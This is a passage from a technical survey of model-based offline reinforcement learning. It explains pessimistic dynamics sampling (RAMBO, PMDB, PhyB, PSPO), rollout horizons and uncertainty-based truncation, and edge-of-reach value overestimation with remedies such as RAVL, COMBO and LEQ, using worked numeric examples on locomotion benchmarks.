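RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, does away with the uncertainty estimate. It treats offline learning as a game between the policy and the dynamics model. The policy tries to raise its return in the model, and the model tries to lower it without contradicting the log. In outline, the model minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{data}}\big[\log \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\big] \;+\; w\,\hat\eta(\pi),$$

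where the first term is the usual maximum-likelihood loss and $w$ is a small weight on the policy's return in the model. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current model and adjusting the model against the current policy.

Suppose the model predicts that a kick absent from the log is equally likely to produce a strong stride worth 100 or a fall worth 10, so the kick's expected value is 55. Changing the odds to 10% for the stride and 90% for the fall lowers that value to 19 but doesn't reduce the likelihood of the logged data, since no recorded transition contradicts the change. For an ordinary step that the log contains thousands of times, the same shift would make the recorded outcomes improbable, so the first term would penalize it. The model's predictions therefore become pessimistic where data are missing, without anyone having to identify those regions.

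The separation is less clean in a neural network, because the same parameters produce predictions inside and outside the data. The weight $w$ also plays the same role as $\lambda$. If it is too small, the policy can still exploit the model, and if it is too large, the model becomes inaccurate on recorded transitions.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* groups RAMBO with methods that simplify the problem to a *robust MDP*, in which the policy maximizes its return under the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, give two reasons why this tends to be too cautious. First, only the return under the worst model counts, and policies that do equally well under that model may differ greatly under the others. Second, the set is usually fixed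 beforehand, although the models that are bad for one policy need not be bad for another.

### Sampling models with a pessimistic bias

Guo and colleagues also object to reward penalties. Several plausible models may predict different next states from which the robot then moves in much the same way, and a penalty on their disagreement makes the policy avoid a harmless situation. Their method, PMDB, keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over dynamics models. In their experiments it gives equal weight to every network in an ensemble. Each imagined step works as follows:

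1. The policy picks an action.
2. The algorithm draws $N$ models at random from the belief.
3. It computes the next-step value $q_i$ for each of them, as MOBILE does.
4. It sorts the values and uses the model with the $k$-th lowest to generate the next state and the update target.

Guo and colleagues use $N=10$ and $k=2$ on all tasks. Suppose the ten values are 10, 60, 78, 80, 82, 83, 84, 85, 88 and 92. The average is about 74, the robust choice gives 10, and PMDB gives 60. If the ten models all lead to values near 80, PMDB applies almost no penalty, even if their predicted states differ widely.

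Random draws also limit the influence of a single pessimistic network. If one network in a hundred predicts a disaster, a robust MDP always uses it. With $k=1$, PMDB uses it when at least one of ten draws selects it, which happens 9.6% of the time. With $k=2$, at least two draws must select it, which happens 0.4% of the time. Using the network less often helps if its prediction is a fluke, but is dangerous if it is the only network that is right.

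Guo and colleagues show that this sampling is equivalent to ordinary training under a reweighted belief that gives the most weight to models at the $(k-1)/(N-1)$ quantile of next-step value. For $N=10$ and $k=2$, that is the 11th percentile. Setting $N=k=1$ removes the pessimism, and letting $N$ grow with the quantile fixed leads back to a robust MDP.

Guo and colleagues compared the return in this pessimistic game with the real return for different values of $k$. On Walker2d medium with $k=1$, the game gave a normalized score of 33, while the policy's real score was 83. On Hopper medium with $k=3$, the game gave 107 and the real score was 91, so the supposed lower bound was too high. The gap between the two returns thus depends on the robot as well as on $k$. During training with their standard setting, the uncertainty of the visited states first fell sharply and then slowly rose. They infer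 that the policy first moved toward the data and later began to move beyond them.

Two methods from 2026 develop the idea in opposite directions. *Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, or PhyB, is meant to allow finer control over pessimism than $k$, which must be a whole number and so permits only a few levels. PhyB averages the $k$ lowest values with weights proportional to $e^{-q_i/\beta}$. For the three lowest values above, 10, 60 and 78, the average is 16 with $\beta=20$ and 41 with $\beta=100$. It approaches 10 as $\beta$ shrinks and 49 as $\beta$ grows, so the designer can choose any level in between.

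The same arithmetic applies to PhyB's guarantee as to the earlier ones. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among the sampled models with probability $1-\delta$, and one of its error terms is $2\delta\gamma^2R\,d/(1-\gamma)^3$. Here $d$ is the largest distance from the true dynamics to the nearest sampled model when the true dynamics are not among them. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$, $R=1$ and $d=0.01$, this term alone is 196. The paper describes its condition as easy to satisfy given sufficient coverage of the data, but an offline log may lack that coverage.

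*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* proposes PSPO, a method that subtracts no uncertainty penalty and samples models without favouring bad outcomes. It is meant to fix excessive pessimism, which keeps a policy from using predictions that are unfamiliar but correct. PSPO gives more weight to models whose predictions agree with the current Q-values, measured by the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma q_i(s,a)$ over a batch of states and actions. The policy update is still somewhat cautious because it limits how far each new policy may move from a reference policy.

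A model can agree with the Q-values and still be wrong about the environment. Suppose $Q(s,a)$ is 101 and the reward is 2. A model that leads to a next-step value of 100 matches, since $2 + 0.99\times100 = 101$. A model that leads to 60 is off by almost 40 and gets little weight. If the true next-step value is 60 and the Q-value is inflated, the weighting favours the wrong model, whose rollouts then help keep the Q-value high. PSPO's convergence proof requires conditions that limit this feedback between models, values and policy, and the paper notes that reweighting the models can lower the return even when the policy update has raised it.

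## Choosing where rollouts start and when they stop

A penalty can lower the reward only of imagined transitions that the algorithm generates. Those transitions depend on where the rollouts start, how long they run and what ends them. These choices can keep the policy near the data even without a penalty.

### Branching from recorded states

Several earlier model-based methods started imagined episodes where real episodes start, with the walker standing upright at step 0. The policy can then learn about step 300 only after the model has predicted the 299 steps before it, and compounding error may have ruined the predicted state by then. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) points out that these methods were tested on shortened versions of the benchmark tasks to cope with this problem.

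Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, the algorithm behind the base procedure, and called its short rollouts from recorded states *branched rollouts*. Because the recorded state can come from any point in an episode, the algorithm can learn about step 300 from a rollout that starts at step 298. Each rollout can last five steps even if the task lasts 1,000, because the Q-value at the last imagined state estimates the rewards that would follow. MBPO compensated for the short length by generating many rollouts, 400 for every real step.

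A drawback of branching is that the start states come from the behaviour policy. If the logged data comes from a walker that shuffles and the new policy runs, one-step branches include the new policy's actions in shuffling states but never reach the running states that those actions lead to.

### What the horizon trades off

Janner and colleagues put both effects into one bound. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action choices of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\varepsilon_{m'}$ bound the model's average one-step error under the new policy, also in total variation. If $\eta_{\text{branch}}(\pi)$ is the return under the branched scheme and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, then

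$$\eta(\pi) \ge \eta_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The two terms with $\varepsilon_\pi$ account for the error from starting rollouts in states the old policy visited. They shrink as $k$ grows, because a longer branch spends more time in states the new policy visits. The last term is the model's error, which grows with every step.

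The two $\varepsilon_\pi$ terms add up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)^2$, so going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps changes the bracket by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{m'} - \gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

An extra step therefore improves the guarantee if the model error is below $\gamma^k$ times the policy shift. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best horizon is as follows.

| Model error $\varepsilon_{m'}$ | Best $k$ |
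|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 0 |
| 0.095 | 6 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 230 |

The best horizon is very sensitive to the model error, and the bound is as loose as those in the previous section. With an error of 0.05 and $r_{\max}=1$, the best horizon of 69 reduces the subtracted amount from 2,000 to about 1,690, but no return can exceed 100. The formula shows why an intermediate horizon might be best, but a designer can't use it to choose one.

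Janner and colleagues first derived a more pessimistic guarantee, which assumes that the error under the new policy could be as large as $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is the error on the old policy's data. Under that assumption, every extra step makes the guarantee worse, so the best choice is never to use the model. To test this assumption, they trained models on one policy's data and measured their error on later policies from the same training run. The error rose as the policies moved away, but more slowly for models with more training data. They used this result to justify a smaller error term, and therefore a horizon above zero.

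In the offline setting, the log contains no data from the new policy, so the designer cannot measure $\varepsilon_{m'}$ and therefore cannot directly check whether a longer horizon would help.

### Short rollouts in practice

In their online experiments, Janner and colleagues varied the rollout length on Hopper. Single-step rollouts kept much of the model's benefit. The best setting started at one step and rose gradually to 15 as the model improved. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, they used single-step rollouts throughout.

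*When to Trust Your Model* also tested whether the imagined data mattered. MBPO makes many more updates per real step than SAC does, so the paper gave SAC the same range of updates without a model. SAC learned slightly faster than usual but did not come close to MBPO.

Janner and colleagues found little sign of model exploitation, which they attribute to their use of short rollouts. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the robots the model tended to underestimate the real return. But these experiments were online, so they provide little evidence about a model fitted once to a fixed dataset.

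*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) uses only single-step rollouts. Because these are so short, the start states largely determine what the imagined data contain. MBPO draws start states uniformly from the recorded states, so if the walker stands still for half the log, about half the rollouts would start with it standing still. This method instead favours a diverse selection of them.

### The share of recorded transitions

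Step 5 of the base procedure trains on a mixture of recorded and imagined transitions. The recorded ones also tie training to the data, because they have the true reward and next state. Much of the earlier work, including MOPO, used a recorded share of 0.05, so a batch of 256 contains about 13 recorded transitions and 243 imagined ones. At a share of 0.8, it contains about 205 recorded and 51 imagined.

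A larger share of recorded transitions isn't always safer, because the update for a recorded transition still bootstraps from an action that the log may not contain. Imagined transitions provide training on such actions. With a share of 1, the algorithm would become ordinary model-free learning, which can perform poorly offline, as SAC's scores show.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tried shares between 0.05 and 0.95, with different values on different benchmarks. Their method, NEUBAY, trains on whole sequences, each with a recorded part followed by an imagined one, so the share sets the weight on the average loss of each part. If a sequence has 300 recorded steps and 100 imagined ones, a share of 0.5 gives each imagined step three times the weight of a recorded one.

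The shares tested on D4RL's twelve locomotion datasets were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8. The old default of 0.05 was best on one dataset, HalfCheetah medium-replay, while 0.5 was best on six and 0.8 on five. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, 0.95 was best on all four datasets where the method scored above zero. A learning rate was tuned at the same time, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the share.

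Ni and colleagues describe a large share of recorded data as a soft regularizer that keeps the policy from relying too much on the model. NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, so the recorded data may partly substitute for one. A method with a penalty could need less recorded data.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A fixed horizon ends every rollout after the same number of steps, whatever states it reaches. Lu and colleagues found that a model's errors come in spikes, so one rollout may hit a bad prediction at step 2 while another could stay accurate for 100 steps. Several methods therefore end a rollout when the uncertainty estimate passes a threshold.

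MOReL's rule sends the rollout to HALT, but here the imagined data end, and the last update still uses the Q-value of the last predicted state. The policy loses no reward for reaching the threshold, so training does not directly discourage it from doing so.

An early example is M2AC (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020, *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*), which cuts off the most uncertain rollouts in each batch. *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead uses a linear formula to compute a rollout length from the ensemble's variance. MACURA (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*) uses a threshold that depends on the uncertainty of the first imagined steps. Infoprop (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025, *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) also tracks the uncertainty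 accumulated along the rollout. Two offline methods, MOPP (2021) and TATU (2023), take the threshold from the recorded data. Ni and colleagues list the settings below.

| Method | Training | A rollout stops when its uncertainty is | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2AC | online | in the top 25% of the batch at that step | 10 |
| MACURA | online | above the 95% quantile of first-step uncertainties | 10 |
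| Infoprop | online | too high at one step, as in MACURA, or in total | about 50 |
| MOPP | offline | above the 85% quantile on the dataset | 16 |
| TATU | offline | above half the maximum on the dataset | 5 |
| NEUBAY | offline | above a chosen quantile on the dataset, by default the maximum | the episode limit |

M2AC's rule is relative, so it cuts a quarter of the batch however accurate the model is. MACURA recomputes its threshold in every round of rollouts from the model's uncertainty at the first step, where the states are recorded but the actions come from the current policy. Online, this lets the threshold adjust as the model improves. Offline, the same rule could become too lenient, because a policy that picks ever less familiar actions would raise the first-step uncertainty and therefore the threshold. A threshold computed from recorded states and actions stays fixed as the policy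 changes.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) calibrates its threshold on rollouts instead. During the last ten warm-up iterations, it records the uncertainty at a chosen step of the rollout and takes the median, then averages the medians from at least three training runs. After a minimum length, rollouts stop once the batch's mean uncertainty reaches the threshold. Because the rule uses the mean, a few highly uncertain rollouts can continue with the rest. If 90 rollouts have an uncertainty of 0.5 and ten have an uncertainty of 10, the mean is 1.45, and a threshold of 2 would let all of them continue.

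Some direct evidence supports stopping rollouts early. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from MBPO and cuts off rollouts when the largest difference between two networks' predictions passes a threshold. On a simulated reaching arm, the method did worse than plain MBPO once the cutoff was removed. This result comes from a single task, in a setting that was not fully offline.

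### A threshold from the recorded data

NEUBAY treats each network in its ensemble as one possible version of the real environment. Its policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can learn to adapt its actions as it gathers evidence about which version it is in. The uncertainty estimate $U(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of the networks' predicted means.

1. Compute $U$ for every recorded state and action. Set the threshold to the $\zeta$ quantile of these values, so that $\zeta=0.99$ puts 99% of the recorded pairs at or below it and $\zeta=1$ gives the largest recorded value.
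2. Draw a recorded trajectory and a step $t$ within it. Give the policy the history up to that step.
3. Pick one network and keep it for the whole rollout. (MBPO picks a new one at every step.)
4. Let the policy choose an action, predict the reward and next state, and store the transition.
5. Stop if $U$ for that state and action is above the threshold, if a known rule says the episode has ended, as when the walker falls, or if the episode has reached its time limit. Otherwise return to step 4.
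6. After a fall, set the value of everything that follows to zero. After the other two kinds of stop, use the Q-value of the last predicted state.

The transition that crosses the threshold stays in the data, as the last one of the rollout.

In a hypothetical example, the uncertainties average 1 on the dataset after scaling. Their 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles are 2, 5 and 12, and their maximum is 30. A rollout starts from recorded step 400, and its uncertainty stays below 2 except at the steps marked in the table.

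| Imagined step | Situation | Uncertainty | A rollout stops here if $\zeta$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upright, familiar torques | 0.6 | – |
| 3 | a foot strikes the floor | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 18 | an unusually long stride | 6 | 0.99 |
| 75 | a speed that is rare in the log | 14 | 0.999 |
| 140 | a 40-degree lean | 35 | 1.0 |

With $\zeta=0.9$, an ordinary foot strike ends the rollout at step 3, although the model may be accurate again right afterwards. With $\zeta=1.0$, the rollout runs to step 140, which is step 540 of the episode.

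A small change in the quantile $\zeta$ can change the rollout horizon a lot. If each imagined step independently had a $1-\zeta$ chance of crossing the threshold, the same rate as in the recorded data, an average rollout would last $1/(1-\zeta)$ steps. That is 10 steps for $\zeta=0.9$, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. In practice, rollouts would usually be shorter because the policy takes actions that the log doesn't contain.

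At $\zeta=1.0$, the single most uncertain recorded transition sets the threshold. One corrupted sensor reading on which the networks disagree strongly could let almost every rollout run to the time limit. A designer using a real log should check the most uncertain transitions before setting $\zeta=1.0$.

### How long the rollouts ran

Ni and colleagues found that the most permissive threshold, $\zeta=1.0$, gave the best results on almost all datasets. On 21 of the 23 tasks they examined with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. Most model-based methods use rollouts of 1 to 20 steps.

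The table shows average scores at each threshold. NeoRL is a locomotion benchmark like D4RL's but with less varied data, and Adroit uses a simulated robot hand. The last two rows exclude datasets where the method scored near zero.

| Benchmark | $\zeta=1.0$ | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
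| D4RL Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| D4RL AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At $\zeta=0.9$, the score fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets. In these failures, the Q-values were far higher than the returns the policies earned. Ni and colleagues attribute this overestimation to the values at the ends of short rollouts (see "Overestimated values at the ends of short rollouts").

The comparison somewhat favours $\zeta=1.0$, because the share of recorded data and the learning rate were tuned at that setting and then reused for the others. Retuning them for each setting might narrow the gap of nearly 60 points, but probably wouldn't close it.

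NEUBAY has no penalty, so this sweep does not show that penalized methods need long rollouts. MOPO typically uses rollouts of one to five steps, and its penalty lowers some values that would otherwise be too high. MOReL's rollouts can run for up to 500 steps. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the HALT state, because once a rollout enters it, inflated Q-values from uncertain regions cannot affect the result.

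Long rollouts can work with a penalty too. Ni and colleagues discuss ADM-v2, another 2026 method, which combines a penalty with full-episode rollouts. In its tests, long horizons helped most when the penalty was strong and could hurt when it was weak. Tuning the horizon and penalty together has also led to longer rollouts than the usual defaults (see "Setting the penalty weight and judging the policy before deployment").

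### Larger ensembles and layer normalization

Rollouts of several hundred steps require a better model, so Ni and colleagues used an ensemble of 100 networks, where MBPO uses seven. With 20 networks, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 71.6, and with five it fell to 65.9. On NeoRL, the average score was 64.7 with 100 networks, 60.3 with 20 and 59.8 with five.

They always trained 128 networks and kept those with the lowest validation error, so the five-network ensemble contained the best five. Its lower score therefore can't be due to higher validation error in the individual networks. But the number of networks affects both the range of models the policy trains in and the uncertainty estimate that ends the rollouts, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

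The extra networks added a fairly modest amount of computing time. Training 128 networks took 6 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1.2 hours for eight. Generating 100 rollouts in parallel took 5.3 seconds with 100 networks and 4.7 seconds with five.

The other change was *layer normalization*, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to a fixed average and spread. If the layer has $m$ units, the rescaled list of numbers always has length $\sqrt m$, however extreme the input was. The network predicts the change in the state by multiplying this list, with its negative entries set to zero, by a matrix of output weights $W$. The predicted mean can therefore move by at most $\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert$ in one step, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. Over $H$ steps,

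$$\lVert \hat s_H - s_0\rVert \le H\sqrt m\,\lVert W\rVert.$$

With 200 units and $\lVert W\rVert=0.05$, the predicted state can move by at most 0.71 per step, or 71 over 100 steps. This limit is very loose for a state whose typical range is about 1, but it grows only linearly with the number of steps. An error that grows by 20% per step would become about 80 million times larger over 100 steps.

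The bound limits how far the prediction can drift from the start state. Since a real robot's state also stays within limits, the error can't grow without limit, but the prediction can still be wrong, such as showing the walker upright when it would have fallen.

Ni and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah medium-expert with 200 rollouts and no uncertainty threshold. Layer normalization kept the predictions bounded and made the predicted rewards more stable, whereas without it the size of the predicted states began to diverge after about ten steps. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated error, so a threshold would have removed many of the parts of rollouts with the largest errors. The models were tested on the dataset they were trained on, and a policy that has learned to exploit the model would be a harder test.

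### Backward and exploratory rollouts

A rollout can also run backward in time. In *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization*, Lai and colleagues (2020) train a second model to predict which earlier state could have led to the current one. Their method, BMPO, generates rollouts in both directions from a real state. The policy then learns from a mixture of forward rollouts, backward rollouts and real data, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

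A ten-step rollout can then run five steps backward and five forward from a real state, so no prediction is more than five steps from that state. Lai and colleagues prove a tighter bound than MBPO's on the gap between model and real returns, and report faster learning and better final performance in online tests.

Backward rollouts have another advantage offline: they end in a recorded state, so they can teach the policy how to return to familiar situations, such as from a slight stumble to an upright stride. If the backward model generates an impossible stumble, the policy learns what to do in a state it will never reach, which may do little harm. It would be more serious if the model were wrong about which action leads back from a real stumble.

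Exploratory rollouts instead seek out unfamiliar transitions. One approach generates the rollouts with a policy that receives a bonus for uncertainty, then trains the final policy on the results with the usual penalty. An uncertainty threshold can keep these rollouts out of regions where the model's predictions are worthless. Giving the final policy the same bonus is risky. Ni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhai and colleagues that an optimistic version of MOPO did well on HalfCheetah random but worse on other D4RL tasks.

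## Overestimated values at the ends of short rollouts

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but each one relies on the Q-network to value the state where it stops. If no rollout continues from that state or a similar one, no update corrects the value. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call these *edge-of-reach* states. They argue that value errors at these states, rather than errors in the model, cause most of the problems that earlier work had found on D4RL.

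### A four-state example

Suppose a robot moves along a line of four states, A, B, C and D. In A, B and C it can stay, which earns 1 per step, or move one state to the right, which earns nothing. In D, every action leaves it there and earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in A, B or C forever is worth 10 and being in D is worth 0, so the best policy is never to move.

The log contains A and B, so rollouts start from those two states. Each rollout lasts two steps, and the model is exact.

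| State | When a rollout can be there | Supplies update targets | Receives updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | start, or later if the robot stays | yes | yes |
| B | start or later | yes | yes |
| C | after one step from B, or two from A | yes | yes |
| D | only after two steps from B | yes | no |

A stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$ updates the value of $s$ using the value of $s'$. D appears only as $s'$. Some rollouts end in C, but others pass through it, so the policy tries actions there and the data include their results.

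The Q-network still returns estimates for D. Suppose D has three actions with estimated values of −20, 0 and 20, and the true value of each is 0. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so the target uses 20. The estimated value of moving right becomes $0.9\times20=18$ from C, 16.2 from B and 14.6 from A. All three are higher than the 10 for staying, so the robot walks to D and earns nothing.

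Sims and colleagues prove the general result that an error of $\epsilon$ at the last state of a $k$-step rollout adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the value at step $t$. At the usual discount of 0.99, an error five steps ahead keeps 95% of its size.

If each value had its own table entry, the error at D would stay at 20. In a neural network it can grow, because the same weights produce the values of C and D. If every point added to the value of C also adds 1.2 points to the value of D, the error of 18 at C makes the error at D $1.2\times18=21.6$, 8% more than before. After 100 such rounds, the error at D is about 44,000.

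A robot's states are continuous, so a predicted posture close to frequently updated ones will usually get a reasonable value. The risk of overestimation is at predicted states far from any frequently updated state. In the extreme case of one-step rollouts, updates apply only to recorded states, so every imagined state that isn't close to a recorded one is edge-of-reach. If the model's predictions are random, almost any state has some tiny chance of appearing earlier in a rollout, so Sims and colleagues extend the definition to states whose probability density at earlier steps is below a small threshold.

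Model-free methods also overestimate the values of actions missing from the logged data. A learned model lets the policy try those actions, but cutting rollouts short causes the same problem for states that appear only at the ends of rollouts.

### Replacing the learned model with the true one

To find out how much of the problem comes from the model, Sims and colleagues replaced it with the true dynamics and kept the rest of the procedure, including the short rollouts. The true dynamics carry no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero, and the three methods reduce to the same unpenalized procedure. Scores should have risen if model errors were the only problem.

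The table gives average D4RL scores over six seeds. The "penalized" columns use MOBILE, which penalizes disagreement about the next state's value. RAVL is the remedy described below.

| Dataset | Penalized, learned model | Penalized, true dynamics (penalty = 0) | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
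| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

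The penalized method's average score fell by more than half when it had a perfect model. Scores collapsed on all three Walker2d datasets but hardly changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. Rollout length may be part of the reason. In the RAVL runs, Sims and colleagues used five-step rollouts on these HalfCheetah datasets and one-step rollouts on the Hopper and Walker2d datasets. If the penalized runs used similar lengths, scores collapsed for the robots with the most edge-of-reach states.

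In the experiment, the penalty was preventing some failure other than model error. This doesn't mean that accurate models are harmful, because nobody with a perfect simulator would limit themselves to one-step rollouts. The finding matters in practice because a designer might well improve the model without changing the rollout length. Sims and colleagues simulated this situation on Walker2d medium-expert by blending the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even with $\lambda$ retuned, while RAVL was much more robust.

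### Locating the error

A simpler test shows where the failure starts. The task takes place on a plane, where the next position is the current position plus the action. Rollouts use the exact dynamics and start inside a square from −2 to 2 in each direction. They last 10 steps, while the task lasts 30.

The policy improved for about 25 epochs. It then shifted toward unfamiliar states and actions with overestimated values, and after about 160 epochs it regularly reached edge-of-reach states. From then on, the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

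Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values at just 0.4% of the states in training, yet the Q-values stayed stable and the policy learned the task. This is the most direct evidence in the paper because nothing else changed, although moving a point on a plane is a much simpler task than controlling a walking robot.

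On D4RL they looked at the rewards instead. Without a penalty, the Q-values on Walker2d medium-expert climbed past $10^{10}$ with a learned model. For rewards to explain a value that large at $\gamma=0.99$, the model would have to predict about $10^8$ per step. The predicted rewards were below 10, and they were close to the true ones:

| Dataset | Average reward per step in the model | Under the true dynamics |
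|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Inflated model rewards therefore can't account for the explosion. But a policy can also exploit the model in other ways. For example, if the model fails to predict a fall, each imagined step may still earn a normal reward.

### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

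The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on the dynamics and trains an ensemble of $N$ Q-networks. Each network's update target uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Where the networks have been updated often, they nearly agree, so the minimum is close to the average. At a state that no update has reached, they tend to differ, and the lowest estimate may be far below the average. For ten normally distributed estimates, the lowest averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a mean of 10, the target would use about 9.7 if the standard deviation is 0.2, and about −21 if it is 20. In the four-state example, a value that low would give the robot no incentive to walk to D. On the plane, the networks disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than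 elsewhere, and RAVL worked about as well as supplying the correct values.

Q-networks can share errors, as dynamics networks can, so taking the minimum of their estimates doesn't help when they all overestimate the same state. To make this less likely, RAVL keeps the networks diverse with a loss term from EDAC, a model-free method that also takes the minimum over an ensemble of Q-networks. EDAC trains its networks on recorded transitions, so their estimates differ whenever the policy picks an action unlike the recorded ones, whereas RAVL trains on actions the policy takes in model rollouts, so the estimates differ mainly in unfamiliar states. This lets RAVL's policy depart further from the recorded data. RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah medium against EDAC's 65.9, and 74.9 against 61.3 on medium-replay.

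RAVL has no penalty for model uncertainty, yet its average with a learned model is just three points below MOBILE's in the first table. Switching to the true dynamics raised RAVL's average by only about two points, even with the diversity weight retuned. Errors in the learned model apparently reduced scores only slightly on these datasets, at least with rollouts this short.

The extra Q-networks add little to the running time. RAVL needs ten on most datasets and 30 on Hopper medium-expert, and even 100 would add only about 1%. But RAVL still needs tuning, and Sims and colleagues chose the diversity weight separately for each dataset from 1, 10 and 100. They describe its effect as minimal, but on HalfCheetah medium-replay the scores ranged from 61.7 to 74.9.

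### Lowering the values of imagined transitions

*COMBO*, which predates RAVL by three years, adapts conservative Q-learning, a model-free method that lowers the value of actions missing from the log. To lower Q-values on imagined state-action pairs and raise them on recorded ones, it minimizes at each iteration

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixture}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big],$$

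where $\beta$ sets the strength and the mixture contains a share $f$ of recorded transitions. If the algorithm could set each Q-value independently, the minimum would be at

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \beta\,\frac{\rho - d}{f d + (1-f)\rho},$$

with $\rho$ and $d$ the frequencies of the pair in the rollouts and in the data. For $\beta=1$ and $f=0.5$, a pair that appears only in rollouts gets its target minus 2, and a pair that appears only in the data gets its target plus 2. A pair that is equally common in both gets exactly its target. The reduction applies at every update, so it accumulates along a path of unfamiliar pairs.

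This adjustment depends on how often a state-action pair appears, not on whether the model predicts it correctly, so a perfect model would not remove it. Sims and colleagues nevertheless list COMBO among the methods that fail as models improve. Their experiment with the true dynamics doesn't establish this, because it covers methods whose penalties become zero. COMBO might still fail, though, because the last state of a rollout appears in the stored transitions only as a next state. If COMBO's implementation lowers values only at states from which the policy acted, it affects the last state only indirectly, through the network's shared weights.

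COMBO's published scores, which Sims and colleagues compiled, average 82.0 on the nine datasets in the first table, well below RAVL's 93.8.

### Pessimistic returns over several steps

Another approach is to rely less on the value estimate at the end of the rollout. LEQ, introduced in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024), combines this with a pessimistic loss.

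An ordinary squared loss pulls a Q-value toward the average of its targets. LEQ multiplies the squared error by $1-\tau$ when the target is below the current estimate and by $\tau$ when it is above, with $\tau$ less than 0.5. This makes the Q-value settle at a *lower expectile*, a kind of average that gives low targets extra weight. For four targets of 80 and one of 20, the average is 68. With $\tau=0.1$, the expectile $m$ satisfies $0.1\times4\,(80-m)=0.9\,(m-20)$, which gives about 38. LEQ therefore needs a sample of imagined outcomes but no separate uncertainty estimate.

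LEQ computes its targets from ten-step rollouts. Each target is a weighted average of the returns from bootstrapping after one step, after two steps and so on. LEQ starts rollouts from both recorded and imagined states, which moves the edge of the region they reach further from the data but does not remove it.

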